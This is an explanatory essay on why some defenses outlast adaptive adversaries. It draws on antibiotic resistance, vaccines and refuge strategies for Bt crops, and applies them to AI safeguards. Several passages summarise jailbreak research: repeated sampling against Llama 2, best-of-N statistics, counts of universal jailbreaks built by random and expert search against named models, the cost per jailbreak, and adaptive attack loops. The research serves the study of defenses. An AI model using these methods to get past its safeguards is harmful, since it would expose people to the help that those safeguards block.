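# Defenses that last against attackers who adapt

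## What it means for a defense to last

An adaptive adversary is an opponent that changes in response to the defense it meets. It may be a population of bacteria or insects that evolves, or people who study a defense and plan a way past it, such as spammers, malware writers and people who misuse AI systems. Some defenses hold against such opponents for decades, and others fail within months. Medicine has examples of both. The bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* causes wound and bloodstream infections. Just six years after penicillin was introduced, most samples of the bacterium from British hospitals were resistant to the drug (Kennedy and Read, 2017, *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*). Smallpox vaccination is far older than penicillin, yet no strain of smallpox that could spread among vaccinated people ever emerged, and the disease is now extinct in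 the wild.

Penicillin was a strong defense when it arrived. Before antibiotics, *S. aureus* in the bloodstream killed up to 80 percent of patients, and *Using genomics to understand meticillin- and vancomycin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus infections* describes a dramatic improvement once doctors had the drug. But penicillin lacked durability, at least in hospitals. Durability is how long a defense keeps most of its protective value in use, and it is separate from strength at launch. A trial in the first month can establish strength but provides little evidence about durability, because the variants that will matter later may not exist yet.

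In crops bred for disease resistance, too, how long a resistance lasts seems to have no correlation with how well it controls disease, and in severe epidemics the two aims can be incompatible. *Assessing the durability and efficiency of landscape-based strategies to deploy plant resistance* (Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues, 2018) reports both findings from earlier work.

### Dating a failure

The date on which a defense failed depends on what counts as failure. *The Silent Pandemic* (Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini, 2026) reviews the early record for penicillin. Two Boston researchers documented resistant *S. aureus* in hospital patients in 1942, a year before the drug became available for medical use in the United States. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found very few resistant staphylococci before 1944. Their share then rose from 12.5 percent in April 1946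 to 38 percent in June 1947 and 59 percent in 1948. Outside hospitals, the drug seemed to last longer. According to *The changing epidemiology of Staphylococcus aureus?*, experts still recommended penicillin against staphylococci in the early 1970s because they believed strains in the community remained largely susceptible, though nobody was surveying those strains systematically.

How long penicillin lasted against staphylococcus depends on what counts as failure. The first resistant strain appeared before the drug went on sale. It took about six years for most hospital samples to be resistant, and experts went on recommending penicillin for nearly thirty.

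The first recorded failure is often the easiest of these dates to find, but it is a poor guide to when a defense loses its practical value. Kennedy and Read compared many vaccines and drugs and found that, in every case, large public health gains continued after the first resistant strain appeared. Entomologists have a separate term for resistance that matters to farmers. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (Carrière and Tabashnik, 2023) uses "practical resistance" for resistance that makes an insect-killing crop less effective and has real consequences for pest control.

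Plant pathologists who try to measure durability usually start from Johnson's definition, in which durable resistance stays effective through a prolonged period of widespread use, under conditions that favor the disease. Lo Iacono, van den Bosch and Gilligan (2013), in *Durable Resistance to Crop Pathogens*, object that "effective", "prolonged" and "widespread" can each be read in several ways, so the definition doesn't provide a procedure for measuring durability. One partial solution is to call a resistance broken when adapted strains reach some share of the pathogen population, but *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes* points out that the share is arbitrary and depends on social and economic circumstances. Rimbaud and colleagues instead record when an adapted mutant first appears in each run of their model, when it first infects a resistant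 plant, and when mutants have spread so widely on resistant plants that they are unlikely to die out.

Another approach adds up the benefit and leaves the calendar aside. Let H(t) be the amount of healthy crop at time t after farmers start planting a resistant variety, and let H* be the level at which the crop settles once the resistance has gone. The durability of the resistance is then the total extra healthy crop:

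durability = ∫ [H(t) − H*] dt

When the pathogen has fully adapted, H(t) equals H* and further planting adds nothing. Lo Iacono and colleagues prefer this measure because it is close to the extra yield a farmer gains. They think it also suits pesticides and antibiotics.

This measure can also give a different result from counting how long the resistance lasts. In an earlier model by two of the same authors, sowing more land with the resistant variety protected more plants at first, but the pathogen overcame the resistance sooner. The two effects canceled, so the total benefit was the same however much land was sown. When Lo Iacono and colleagues added random fluctuations to the model, the total benefit rose with the area sown, because wide planting more often reduced the pathogen population so far that it died out by chance.

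### Five quantities

Five quantities explain much of why one defense outlasts another: how many variants the attacker tries, the chance that any one of them works, how fast a success spreads, how much the attacker gives up to evade the defense, and how fast the defender responds. They apply to both mutant bacteria and reworded prompts, but the AI cases require some terms. A safety classifier is a model that judges whether an exchange with an AI system is harmful and, if so, flags it to be blocked or escalated. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Red-teaming means authorized attempts to break a defense in order to measure or improve it.

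The number of tries and the chance that each succeeds determine how soon the first escape variant, a form of the attack that gets past the defense, appears. Vaccines outlast drugs partly because they act while the infecting population is still small and has few mutants. The damage after that depends on how the variant spreads. Barber thought that a minority of resistant strains spreading through the hospital had caused the rise she measured, and she later found that nurses who began work on the wards soon carried resistant bacteria in their noses. Jailbreaks spread faster and need no physical contact. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the research organization FAR.AI, took most of its attack methods from published papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers.

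Evading a defense often harms the attacker in some other way. In biology this harm is called a fitness cost, which Carrière and Tabashnik define as the harm that resistance genes do to a pest where the toxin is absent. If it is large, escape variants become less common wherever the defense is missing. Lo Iacono and colleagues cite a review that treats the durability of a plant's resistance gene as a direct function of this fitness cost, though they add that pathogen and host population sizes also matter. Similarly, jailbreaks seemed for a while to make a model's answers worse, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, and conclude that nobody should rely on it for safety.

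Defenders differ in how fast they can respond. A company that serves a model from its own computers can block a jailbreak prompt once it becomes popular, and Timm and colleagues expect word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well for that reason. A company that releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, cannot patch the copies. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), on defenses against malicious retraining of such models, stresses that the developer chooses the defense before release and the attacker decides afterwards how long to train.

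### The chance of at least one escape

Suppose that each try gets past a defense with probability p, and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p. All of N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

P(at least one escape) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, a thousand tries give about a 0.1 percent chance of an escape. Against the same defense, a million tries give about a 63 percent chance, and three million about 95 percent. When p is small, the chance of an escape depends almost entirely on the product of N and p. An attacker therefore needs ten times as many tries to have the same odds against a defense that is ten times harder to beat, but this helps the defender little if the attacker can easily make that many more tries.

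*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to AI models and reports an experiment that shows the effect. In the baseline run, Llama 2, an old open-weight model from Meta, complied with none of fifty harmful requests sent without a jailbreak. The researchers then sent each request a hundred times, unchanged, and a grading model marked at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests. Some of that half may be grading error, since choosing the worst of a hundred answers also picks out the grader's mistakes, and a number of the outputs were incoherent or off topic. Still, a single refusal was poor evidence that the model would keep refusing.

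Independence is an assumption, and real attackers break it in both directions. Bacteria that descend from one parent share most of their weaknesses, so a million of them may amount to far fewer separate tries. A person who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. There is an exact version that needs no independence. Let p₁ be the chance that the first try works, p₂ the chance that the second works given that the first failed, and so on. Then

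P(at least one escape) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

The simple formula is the special case in which failure teaches the attacker nothing and every p is equal.

Using a single value of p is a further simplification, because some targets are much easier to break than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the chance of success vary between harmful requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that remain unbroken after many tries then shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where α is a parameter of the curve, which is far slower than the simple formula gives. With the settings from one of the paper's simulations (α = 0.4, β = 4), a single try succeeds about 9 percent of the time on average. If every request had that same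 9 percent chance, fewer than one in ten thousand would survive a hundred tries. With varied chances, about 26 percent survive a hundred tries and 11 percent survive a thousand, because the easier requests are broken early and the harder ones remain.

This kind of variation can also reverse a ranking. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The attack that did worse on a single try was ahead by the fifteenth.

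### Blind variation and deliberate search

Evolution gets past a defense such as a drug through selection among mutations that arise without regard to it. The drug kills the susceptible majority, and the survivors' descendants inherit whatever saved them. A mutant that fails leaves no record. Each intermediate step also has to survive, so a route that needs two changes, each useless alone, can take a very long time. People and AI systems that plan have neither limit. They can learn about the rule behind a refusal from the prompt that was refused, and their plans can include steps that gain nothing by themselves. Attackers can also describe a method to strangers, who then rebuild it in a new form.

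In July 2026, Timm and colleagues published something close to a controlled comparison. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, one of which shows the model a made-up technical manual with gaps to fill in. A program combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations by hand. The team counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

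| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Experience raised an attack's chance of success from 6.3 to 77 percent on Grok and from 1.8 to 46 percent on Gemini. The gain came mostly from exploiting weak points that the random attacks had also hit, since both methods did best in much the same domains. Even where every random attack failed, the chance of success may not be zero. By the escape formula, a thousand failures in a row are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a 0.3 percent chance of success per random attack.

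The comparison probably understates what deliberate search can do. The red-teamer drew on past experience, but none of the 1,500 attacks changed course in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out methods that do this because each needs a resource-intensive search against the live model. *AJAR* (2026), which describes a red-teaming tool, attributes the success of newer conversational attacks to their ability to react to refusals and revise the strategy. As a toy example, suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at one in a million and doubles after each failure. The chance of succeeding within twenty tries is then about 73 percent. No real attacker improves so steadily, but even slow learning can do more than a large number of attempts that ignore the model's answers.

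Blind search benefits from making many attempts, and automation now gives AI attackers some of the same advantage. With FAR.AI's tools, finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attackers can also combine blind search with guided search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop common to many attacks on AI models, in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them against the defense, selects the best, and updates whatever produces the next batch. One of the paper's attacks is a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates evolution. Selection works much as it does in bacteria, but a language model suggests the mutations, so the variation isn't blind.

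### An attacker who knows the design

Attackers can also find out how a defense works, and cryptographers have long planned for this. In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) explains the one that now bears his name: a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy steals the whole system. Only the key needs to be secret, and users can change it. The paper extends the idea to all security systems, arguing that designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace because any secret could be a point of failure.

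The mathematician Claude Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* assumes that the enemy knows the system, and gives two reasons for doing so even though enemies often do not. First, doubt about the type of cipher can count as part of the key, and it tends to be a small part, since an enemy unsure among three types must consider three sets of keys instead of one. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", as a designer must expect the system to be discovered eventually. The second reason matters more for durability, because a secret design may add a good deal to a defense's strength at launch and then lose that added strength in a single leak.

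Nasr and colleagues apply the principle to AI and assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power. They ask whether such an attacker can break a defense at all, not how many resources the attack takes. This is a reasonable test of a claim to robustness, but it is harsher than durability requires, because a defense that makes every attack take a lot of resources can keep much of its value after a well-funded team has beaten it once.

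Opponents that evolve can adapt to a defense without finding out how it works. For example, keeping the formula of a plant's toxin secret would not slow the adaptation of insects that feed on the plant for many generations.

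## Insect-killing crops and the refuge strategy

The first corn and cotton engineered to kill insect pests went on sale in 1996, and their use since then has been a test of how fast insects adapt to a plant toxin. The crops carry genes from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a bacterium that infects insects, and make the bacterium's insect-killing proteins in their tissues. Farmers planted a cumulative total of more than a billion hectares of Bt crops from 1996 to 2019, according to *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* (Guan, Dai and colleagues, 2023).

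The proteins work inside the gut of an insect that eats the plant. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps in caterpillars. The toxin binds to receptors on the cells that line the gut. Bound toxin molecules then join together and make pores in the cell membrane. Charged particles and water flow in, and the cells swell and burst. The larva dies of gut damage, starvation or infection. The proteins do not harm people or most other animals. An insect can survive if a mutation alters a receptor so that the toxin no longer binds to it properly.

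Models published in 1997 predicted that pests could overcome Bt crops in as little as three years, as Tabashnik recalls in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (2025). The main plan for delaying resistance was to leave some plants unprotected.

### Why a refuge slows resistance

A refuge is an area without the toxin, where susceptible pests survive and breed. The case for refuges depends on how insects inherit resistance. An insect has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Resistance is recessive if an insect needs two copies of the resistance version, or allele, to survive the toxin, and dominant if one copy is enough. Entomologists measure dominance with a number, h, which runs from 0 for completely recessive resistance to 1 for completely dominant resistance.

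The dose of toxin affects h. A plant that makes little toxin may kill ordinary insects but not those with one resistance allele, while a plant that makes a lot kills both. Seed companies therefore aim for a "high dose", which *Reduced susceptibility of western corn rootworm* defines as 25 times the dose needed to kill 99 percent of susceptible insects. Against a high dose, only insects with two resistance alleles should survive. If one gene copy in a thousand is the resistance allele, about one insect in a million has two. A survivor will almost certainly mate with one of the many susceptible insects from a nearby refuge. Their offspring each inherit only one resistance allele, so the Bt crop kills them.

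A short calculation shows how much this helps. Let q be the frequency of the resistance allele and φ the share of the pest population that grows up in the refuge. If insects mate at random, a share q² of them have two resistance alleles, 2q(1−q) have one, and (1−q)² have none. Suppose every insect in the refuge survives, and only those with two resistance alleles survive on the crop. Then all of the q² live, along with a share φ of the rest, so the survivors amount to q² + φ(1−q²) of the original population. Insects with two resistance alleles pass on nothing else, and those with one pass it on half the time. The frequency in the next generation is therefore

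q' = [q² + φq(1−q)] / [q² + φ(1−q²)]

With q = 0.001 and φ = 0.2, the resistance allele at first becomes about 0.4 percent more common each generation. Its growth accelerates as it spreads, but it would still take about 250 generations to reach a frequency of one half. That would be about fifty years for pink bollworm, a caterpillar that eats cotton seeds and has five generations a year in Arizona. If one copy is enough for survival, the allele becomes about five times as common in the first generation and reaches a frequency of 48 percent after five generations, or one year in Arizona.

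While the allele is rare, a simpler formula covers everything in between:

growth per generation ≈ (h + q) × (1 − φ)/φ

A higher dose reduces h, and a larger refuge reduces (1 − φ)/φ. These two terms multiply, so the size of the refuge matters more when the dose is low, and vice versa. The table shows how much the allele's frequency grows in one generation, starting from q = 0.001.

| Insects with one resistance allele that survive on the crop | 20 percent refuge | 5 percent refuge |
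|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 4.4 percent | 21 percent |
| All | about 5-fold | about 19-fold |

A high dose without a refuge can fail in one generation, because the only survivors are insects with two resistance alleles and all their offspring are resistant.

The calculation leaves out fitness costs, so in this model the resistance allele can never become less common. Carrière and Tabashnik compared pests and found that practical resistance was associated with low fitness costs and with resistant insects surviving almost as well on Bt plants as on ordinary ones. The model also assumes that insects from the crop and the refuge mix freely. In *Combining the high‐dose/refuge strategy and self‐limiting transgenic insects in resistance management*, Zhou, Alphey and colleagues (2018) attribute most of the recent failures to a low dose, resistance that was not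 recessive, or farmers who did not plant the refuge.

### The field record

Entomologists count one case for each combination of pest species, toxin and country. A case counts as practical resistance only if more than half the insects in a population are resistant. Guan and colleagues report 3 such cases in 2005 and 26 by 2020. Tabashnik's list, updated in August 2024, has 30 cases of practical resistance among 80 monitored cases. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (2025) reports at least 31.

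The count of resistance cases has risen partly because Bt crops have spread to more places and new toxins have been introduced, so the rise doesn't mean that each crop is failing faster. *Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops and prospects for sustainability* found 16 cases of practical resistance by 2016 and 17 in which susceptibility had not declined. Resistance took just over five years on average in the 16 failures, according to a summary by the Genetic Literacy Project (2017), while some crops still worked after twenty years. The five-year average leaves out every crop that has not failed, so it is a poor estimate of how long a typical Bt crop lasts.

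A crop can remain valuable even after insects develop practical resistance to its toxin. In 2005, entomologists demonstrated practical resistance to the toxin Cry2Ab2 in the corn earworm, also known as the bollworm, in American cotton. Yields of cotton with that toxin peaked later, between 2010 and 2012, according to *Magnitude and Extent of Helicoverpa zea Resistance Levels to Cry1Ac and Cry2Ab2*.

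### Pink bollworm in three countries

Pink bollworm was exposed to much the same toxins in the United States, China and India, with very different results. In Arizona, ordinary cotton made up more than a quarter of all cotton every year from 1996 to 2005. According to *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*, compliance with the refuge rules ranged from 70 to 100 percent across regions, Bt cotton killed virtually all susceptible larvae, and resistance was fully recessive. Susceptibility did not decline, although resistance alleles were fairly common there at the start and the simple model would therefore predict rapid failure. Fabrick and colleagues attribute this to fitness costs and incomplete resistance as well as the refuges.

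From 2006, American regulators let Arizona's cotton farmers stop planting refuges because an eradication campaign was releasing sterile moths as a substitute. The campaign released 11.4 billion of them over the state's cotton between 2006 and 2014.

A resistant moth that mated with a sterile one left no offspring, so the rare survivors of Bt cotton could not start a resistant population. Tabashnik reports that inspectors opened 86,413 bolls (seed pods) of ordinary cotton between 2010 and 2018 and found no larvae. In 2018 the US Department of Agriculture declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas.

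India approved cotton with the toxin Cry1Ac in 2002 and a version with a second toxin, Cry2Ab, in 2006. The government required refuges of at least 20 percent, but farmers widely ignored the rule. Researchers found resistance to Cry1Ac in insects collected in Gujarat in 2008, and by 2015 resistance to the two-toxin cotton was widespread.

Fabrick and colleagues argue that management explains the difference between the countries, because mutations in the same two genes give resistance in all three. This is good evidence against the idea that American and Chinese insects lacked the necessary genes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of refuges. Bt cotton in India and China also fell short of a high dose, as Wan, Huang and colleagues (2012) note in *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China*. Arizona had both a high dose and refuges, while India had neither.

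China's experience is more informative about refuges because farmers kept the same toxin while the refuge changed. In the Yangtze River Valley, Bt cotton rose from 9 percent of the crop in 2000 to 94 percent in 2009, and the government required no refuge. Wan and colleagues fed larvae from the valley a fixed concentration of Cry1Ac that kills susceptible insects. From 2005 to 2007, none of 24 field populations had any survivors. From 2008 to 2010, 15 of 27 did, although median survival was only 1.6 percent.

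Farmers then turned to cheaper seed from the second generation of crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton. First-generation plants have one copy of the Bt gene, and when they breed with each other, about a quarter of their offspring inherit none. These offspring, scattered at random through each field, served as a refuge. Resistance fell in tests from 2011 to 2015, and the insects remained susceptible until at least 2017. Tabashnik and Carrière (2019), in *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm*, stress that the farmers created these refuges unknowingly, while seeking lower costs and better yields.

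### Refuges against dominant resistance

The cotton bollworm, a different species that eats many crops, is a harder test. In northern China it acquired a mutation that gives largely dominant resistance to Cry1Ac. From 2006 to 2020, Guan and colleagues tested the DNA of 10,954 moths and the resistance of more than 129,000 larvae from 25 sites in six provinces. The frequency of the mutation rose from 0.001 in 2006 to 0.10 in 2016, a hundred times the usual limit for a "rare" allele. It was still 0.10 in 2020, although the researchers had expected it to rise rapidly.

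Farmers reduced the area planted with cotton by 78 percent between 2010 and 2019, mainly because of labor costs, low prices and policies that favored corn. Corn and the bollworm's other food plants in the region contained no Bt toxin, so all of them served as refuge. After adjusting for how many bollworms each crop produces, the researchers estimate that the refuge averaged 66 percent from 2007 to 2015 and 85 percent from 2016 to 2019.

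Researchers compared the field data with a genetic model that used measured values for dominance (h = 0.79), fitness costs and incomplete resistance. The model predicted that the resistance mutation's frequency would pass 75 percent by 2007 with no refuge, and by 2009 with only ordinary cotton as a refuge. With all the other food plants included, it predicted 13 percent in 2020, close to the observed 10 percent. Insecticide spraying did not explain the halt in the mutation's rise, since it had changed in the opposite direction from what that explanation requires.

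The refuge probably could not have stopped the mutation from spreading by itself. By the rough formula above, expanding the refuge from 66 to 85 percent only slows the growth of a rare allele with this dominance from about 41 to 14 percent a generation, so fitness costs must have helped stop it. The halt may also be temporary. The share of larvae surviving the toxin rose from 7.6 percent in 2016 to 9.3 percent in 2020, though that increase is too small to distinguish from chance, and other mutations contribute to resistance. A refuge this large also has drawbacks. Guan and colleagues cite work linking the move away from cotton to more moths, lost yield and heavier spraying on other crops.

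### Crops with two or more toxins

Seed companies have also put two or more toxins that kill the same pest into one plant, a design known as a pyramid. An insect that resists one toxin should die from the other, and if the two kinds of resistance are independent, the chance of an insect having both is the product of two small numbers. Wang, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of Asian Corn Borer Resistance to Bt Toxins*, list five conditions that matter most for a pyramid to last:

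- Each toxin kills all or nearly all susceptible insects by itself.
- Resistance to each toxin is recessive.
- There is no cross-resistance, meaning that no single change defeats both toxins.
- Refuges are large enough.
- Farmers do not grow plants with only one of the toxins at the same time.

The last condition matters because single-toxin plants let the pest evolve resistance to one toxin at a time. An insect that resists toxin A but not toxin B dies on a plant that makes both, but it thrives on one that makes only A, so resistance to A spreads there. Once most insects resist A, the two-toxin plant relies on B alone. Experiments with diamondback moths on Bt broccoli confirmed that exposure to both kinds of plant at once sped up resistance to two-toxin plants.

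Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the other four conditions fail. They raised Asian corn borers for 14 generations on food containing one toxin or two, with no refuge, at doses that initially killed about half the larvae. Insects raised on the toxin Cry1Ab alone became 28 times as resistant to it as the original strain. Those raised on Cry1Ab and a second toxin became 32 or 60 times as resistant, depending on the second toxin, so adding a toxin did not reliably delay resistance. The test was deliberately close to a worst case, and most real fields fall between it and the broccoli experiments.

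Field results differed between Australia and the United States. Australian growers planted Cry1Ac cotton with refuges of 70 percent from 1996 to 2003, then switched completely to cotton with both Cry1Ac and Cry2Ab in 2004. Their two main bollworm species were still susceptible to both toxins when growers moved to a three-toxin cotton in 2016. American growers had refuges as small as 4 percent, and Tabashnik dates resistance to Cry1Ac in the American bollworm to 2002. They then grew one-toxin and two-toxin cotton side by side from 2003 to 2010, and the insect became resistant to both. The countries differed in other ways too. The American bollworm is a different species, it was already resistant to Cry1Ac when growers adopted two-toxin cotton, and it also feeds on corn, most of which makes related toxins.

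Western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat corn roots, has evolved resistance to one Bt toxin after another. None of the Bt proteins used against it reaches a high dose. In 2009, farmers in Iowa noticed severe damage to corn that made the toxin Cry3Bb1, a type of corn sold since 2003. Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues (2011), in *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm*, found that the damaged fields had grown this corn for at least three years in a row and that their rootworms survived unusually well on it in the laboratory. *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* describes cross-resistance to two similar toxins and reports that each ring of roots lost to the larvae cuts yield by 15 to 17 percent.

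McCulloch and Gassmann explain in *Applying a computer model to evaluate the evolution of resistance* (2024) that rootworms had already evolved resistance to Cry3Bb1 by the time companies combined it with an unrelated toxin, Gpp34/Tpp35Ab1. Rootworms later evolved resistance to that toxin too. In *Development and characterization of western corn rootworm* (2026), Moar, Khajuria and colleagues at the seed company Bayer report resistance to all five Bt proteins now used against the pest. The only remaining trait without reported field resistance is DvSnf7, which uses RNA to switch off a gene in the insect.

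Combining the new trait, DvSnf7, with older Bt toxins has not restored full protection. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* analyzed 998 measurements from 12 field studies and found more root damage to corn with this combination where rootworms resisted its Bt toxins. The rootworms showed no apparent strong cross-resistance to DvSnf7. The likelier explanation is that the corn then relied mainly on DvSnf7, which is better at reducing the number of adult beetles than at protecting roots.

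### Who plants the refuge

A refuge costs the farmer who plants it, because pests do more damage there, but it benefits everyone whose fields share the same insects. Suppose a refuge costs one farmer $1,000 in lost yield and preserves $20,000 worth of future pest control, spread evenly over 100 farms. The farmer's share is $200, so the farmer loses $800 by planting the refuge, even though the 100 farms together gain $19,000.

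*Too much of a good thing* (2025), published in *Science*, drew on 12 years of field trials and seed-use data from ten Midwestern states, according to Iowa State University. The study estimated that planting too much rootworm-resistant corn had cost American farmers $1.6 billion, Beckwith reports in *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt*. The economist David Hennessy, one of the researchers, says in Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025) that farmers ignore the harm that growing resistance does to others, but that many also used more of the seed than was profitable for themselves, especially in the eastern Corn Belt. Better information about their own costs and returns could help those farmers even without enforcement.

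The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has relied on planting rules. Early rules for Bt corn that targeted the European corn borer, a stem-boring caterpillar, required at least 20 percent of a farm's corn to be non-Bt and within 0.8 kilometers of the Bt field (Sappington, *Critical Facets of European Corn Borer Adult Movement Ecology*, 2024). The requirement was 50 percent for single-toxin corn in cotton-growing regions (Dively, Venugopal and Finkenbinder, *Field-Evolved Resistance in Corn Earworm to Cry Proteins*, 2016).

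For multi-toxin corn in the Corn Belt, the EPA also allows companies to mix 5 percent non-Bt seed into the bag. This solves the problem of compliance, because farmers plant the refuge along with the crop. But the refuge is much smaller and depends on both toxins working. If one has already failed and the other is not at a high dose, the crop is closer to the bottom right of the table above than to the top left. A caterpillar that moves between plants in a mixed field may also get only a partial dose. Sappington adds that mixtures can work poorly against the corn borer, because many of its moths mate only after leaving the field where they grew up. Dively and colleagues reported in 2016 that farmers in the South, where corn earworm is a bigger threat, still had to plant a separate 20 percent refuge.

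### Finding resistance early

Companies that sell Bt corn in the United States and Canada must test pest populations every year. The standard method, also used in the Yangtze River Valley, is to feed larvae a dose that should kill any susceptible insect. This method can miss recessive resistance until late. If the resistance allele has a frequency of 1 percent, about 2 percent of insects have one copy and die in the test as susceptible insects do. Only one in 10,000 has two copies and survives, so a test of 1,000 larvae would have no survivors nine times out of ten. DNA screening can detect single copies, but only of known mutations.

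A third method is to plant Bt crops and watch for damage. From 1996 to 2016, Dively and colleagues grew Bt sweet corn beside matching non-Bt corn at University of Maryland research farms. They opened 50 to 100 ears in each plot and used the non-Bt corn to check whether more damage just reflected more earworms that year. When the first Bt sweet corn went on sale, it gave more than 95 percent control in most trials. Between 2008 and 2011, the share of undamaged ears in Maryland ranged from 8 to 73 percent.

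Monitoring can miss resistance when it focuses on the places where resistance is most expected. The European corn borer seemed to be the refuge strategy's clearest success, with high-dose crops and no practical resistance for two decades. US monitoring concentrated on the Corn Belt, where planners expected the strongest selection pressure. In 2018, resistance to the toxin Cry1Fa was found in Nova Scotia, on Canada's Atlantic coast, where nobody had been monitoring. Cornfields there are small and isolated, so few susceptible moths fly in from elsewhere. Single-toxin corn and poorly planted refuges seem to have made the problem worse, Sappington says. Test plots grown across Canada from 2019 to 2023 revealed the first resistance to two more toxins, according to *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer*.

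Detecting resistance helps only if somebody acts on it. In *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops*, Yan, Jing and Wang (2026) propose deciding the responses in advance: more sampling after an early warning, changes to planting once tests confirm resistance, and withdrawal of the failed toxin once crops are damaged. Their review, which has an author at the seed company Syngenta, aims to make the American system respond faster and more consistently. Canada had little time to contain the corn borer because the insect is a strong flier. Resistance to Cry1Fa has since appeared in Quebec and in Manitoba. Manitoba is so far west of Nova Scotia that Sappington suspects resistance evolved there separately.

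## Antibiotics and vaccines

Farmers can slow the evolution of resistance by leaving part of a field unprotected, but doctors cannot leave sick patients untreated for that purpose, so medicine has needed other ways to make its defenses last. Pathogens (disease-causing microbes) usually evolve resistance to drugs quickly but seldom evolve resistance to vaccines, even though both create strong selection pressure, the advantage that a defense gives to variants that evade it. Kennedy and Read try to explain this difference.

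Kennedy and Read argue that pathogens evolve resistance to vaccines less readily than to drugs because vaccines act early in an infection and produce immunity that attacks many targets at once. The fact that many vaccines target viruses rather than bacteria does not seem to explain the difference. Influenza and herpes viruses became resistant to antiviral drugs within a few years of the drugs' approval, while several bacteria have never overcome the vaccines against them.

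### Early action and many targets

Most infections start with a small number of microbes. By the time a patient feels ill and takes a drug, the microbes have usually multiplied for hours or days, and their population is large enough to include many mutants. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks much sooner. In rodents, vaccination against tuberculosis reduced the peak number of bacteria 100- to 100,000-fold. In monkeys, measles vaccination reduced the amount of virus at least 1,000-fold. By the escape formula given earlier, a population 1,000 times smaller is about 1,000 times less likely to contain a rare escape variant.

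Acting early in an infection also makes it harder for a resistant variant to spread. Suppose a mutation gives partial resistance, so that treatment still clears the infection but takes longer. A patient who starts a drug after symptoms appear is often already infectious, and slower clearance gives the mutant extra days to infect other people. In a vaccinated person, the same mutant may never become numerous enough to infect anyone else, so partial resistance gives it no advantage. Drug resistance can therefore build up in small steps, while vaccine resistance may require a single large change.

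The number of targets matters for similar reasons. A drug often blocks one step in one chemical pathway. A vaccine usually presents the immune system with several proteins, each with several sites where antibodies can attach. Healthy people who received a tetanus booster had about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin. A mutation that changes one site leaves the others open to attack, so a variant needs several changes to escape. Antibodies also differ from person to person, so a variant that escapes one person's immunity may fail in the next person. In Kennedy and Read's mathematical model, early action and multiple targets together delay resistance much more than either does alone.

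The best evidence about timing comes from zidovudine, the first drug against HIV. It routinely led to resistance when doctors gave it by itself to infected patients. When health workers took it just after exposure to the virus, it reduced their risk of infection fivefold. But giving a drug early, to healthy people, can help resistant strains spread if they are already circulating.

Laboratory work supports the argument about targets. Measles and polio viruses have not evolved to escape their vaccines, but both can escape a single type of antibody in the laboratory. Influenza viruses also readily escape single antibodies, but they escape much less often when researchers use several at once.

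### The multiplication rule

Doctors can give a drug treatment several targets by combining drugs. Suppose a fraction *a* of the bacteria in a patient resist drug A and a fraction *b* resist drug B. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, then a fraction *b* of the A-resistant bacteria also resist B, and the share that resists both is *a* × *b*. In a population of N bacteria,

expected number resistant to both = N × a × b

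When this number is far below one, it is also roughly the chance that the patient has any such bacteria. Each extra drug multiplies it by another small fraction.

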